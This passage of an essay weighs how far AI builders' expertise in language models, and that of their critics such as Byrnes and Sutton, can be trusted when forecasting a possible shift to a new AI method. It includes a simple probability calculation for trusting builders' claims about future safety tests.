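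Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence of a speed-up than the laboratory's release schedule makes it seem. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which could by itself account for a good deal of progress. The safety report is better evidence because it assesses the question directly. It has a conflict of interest, though, because a laboratory that reports a large acceleration invites demands for tighter safeguards.

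Both accounts concern systems that people still direct closely. Google's engineers presumably know the Gemini 4 models well, even if AI wrote most of the code. Builders would lose their hands-on knowledge later, if AI agents began choosing the designs.

Byrnes doubts that language models will get that far. He expects them to help find the next method much as search engines and programming libraries help researchers now. To explain how a simple idea can stay hidden, he mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a $1 million prize. AI helped find a proof in November 2026. Byrnes's point about hidden ideas still stands, since mathematicians had missed the proof for more than 160 years, but a tool that can help settle such a problem is hard to compare to a search engine. Designing a new learning method differs from pure mathematics, though,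 because agents can write and run the program in an afternoon but may need large, expensive experiments to learn whether it keeps improving with scale.

Patel combines the two positions. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that language models would reach AGI first and that the successors they build "will almost certainly be based on Richard's vision". In that case, builders' knowledge of language models would stay useful until AGI and lose much of its value just afterwards, when mistakes about the new systems could matter most.

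### A sum for one yes-or-no claim

Suppose a builder says that a particular safety test will still catch a particular fault in the systems of a few years' time. Assume that builders are right about such claims 85% of the time if the method persists, and 50% of the time if it doesn't, which is no better than tossing a coin. With *p* as the probability that the method persists, the claim deserves this much trust:

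trust = *p* × 0.85 + (1 − *p*) × 0.50

If persistence is 90% likely, trust is 0.765 + 0.05 = 81.5%. If it is 40% likely, trust is 0.34 + 0.30 = 64%. Using the rough rates from translation, trust would be about 80% for a claim about two years ahead, 74% for five years and 66% for ten. Someone who fully agreed with Byrnes would set *p*, the probability of persistence, to zero for any claim about superintelligence, and so would learn nothing from the builder's answer.

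The 50% is an assumption, and it should vary with the claim. A builder who says that large training runs will keep losing several processors a day is drawing on general engineering, and might be right 80% of the time even under a new method. If the current method has a 40% chance of persisting, trust in that claim is 82%. A builder who extends a trend that belongs to the old method could easily be right less than half the time after a change. If such claims came true only 20% of the time, trust would be 46%, and the claim would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This gap of 36 points is about twice the difference between 90% and 40% persistence in the original calculation, so what a claim rests on can matter more than how long the method is likely to last.

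Estimating *p* well is harder, because the obvious people to ask are the builders. The speech researchers surveyed in 2003 were experts on hidden Markov models, yet a large minority were badly wrong about how long the models would last.

### Whether the critics are better guides

Builders can reply that people like them often led the change. Girshick went from part models to R-CNN, and several researchers who wrote the 2012 speech article later helped to remove more of the system it described. Such cases show that good builders can recognise a better method and bring useful knowledge to it, but not that they predicted it. Peter Brown of IBM, for example, had wrongly expected decision trees to come next in language modelling. Builders' judgement of a new method probably deserves more trust once the method has produced a competitive result, because they can then test it.

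A change of method also makes critics' knowledge less useful. Someone who has spent years cataloguing the faults of language models may have little to say about a system that learns in another way. Minsky and Papert understood the perceptron's limits very well and still guessed wrong about networks with more layers. Policy can go out of date in the same way. Byrnes complains that campaigns against AI focus so heavily on language models that researchers working on replacements can present themselves as allies. He thinks most of them are sincere in this, but considers their work the most dangerous of all.

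Outsiders who turned out to be right about a new method, such as Jelinek, Hinton and LeCun, were usually building it. Their success is a reason to listen to people with hands-on expertise in out-of-favour methods.

A builder's experience is much less help in choosing among unfashionable methods. Douglas Lenat was an experienced builder with an unfashionable method, and his Cyc project never did what he had hoped. If ten groups each insist that their own method will replace language models, and only one method can, then at most one group is right. Without other evidence, an outsider should give the groups an average chance of no more than 10%, however sure they sound.

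Today's best-known critics also have a stake in which approach succeeds. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. In the piece, Sutton says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind their algorithm. LeCun has also founded a company to pursue his alternative. These critics are worth hearing because of their hands-on knowledge, but they have as much reason as Pachocki to believe in their own approach.

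Byrnes studies brain-like AI to make it safe, and he hopes that attempts to build it will fail for now. He has no working system to base his estimates on. He says that nobody knows how the human cortex works and that the dozens of theories about it conflict. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years is therefore much less certain than a builder's estimate for the next language model, though they are forecasts of different things.

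Sutton's own record shows that a good general theory can help a forecaster anticipate a broad trend but still miss a specific result. He told Patel that he had always been rooting for simple, general methods, so he was not very surprised when they beat methods that relied on built-in knowledge. But he had not expected neural networks to be so effective at language, because "language seemed different".
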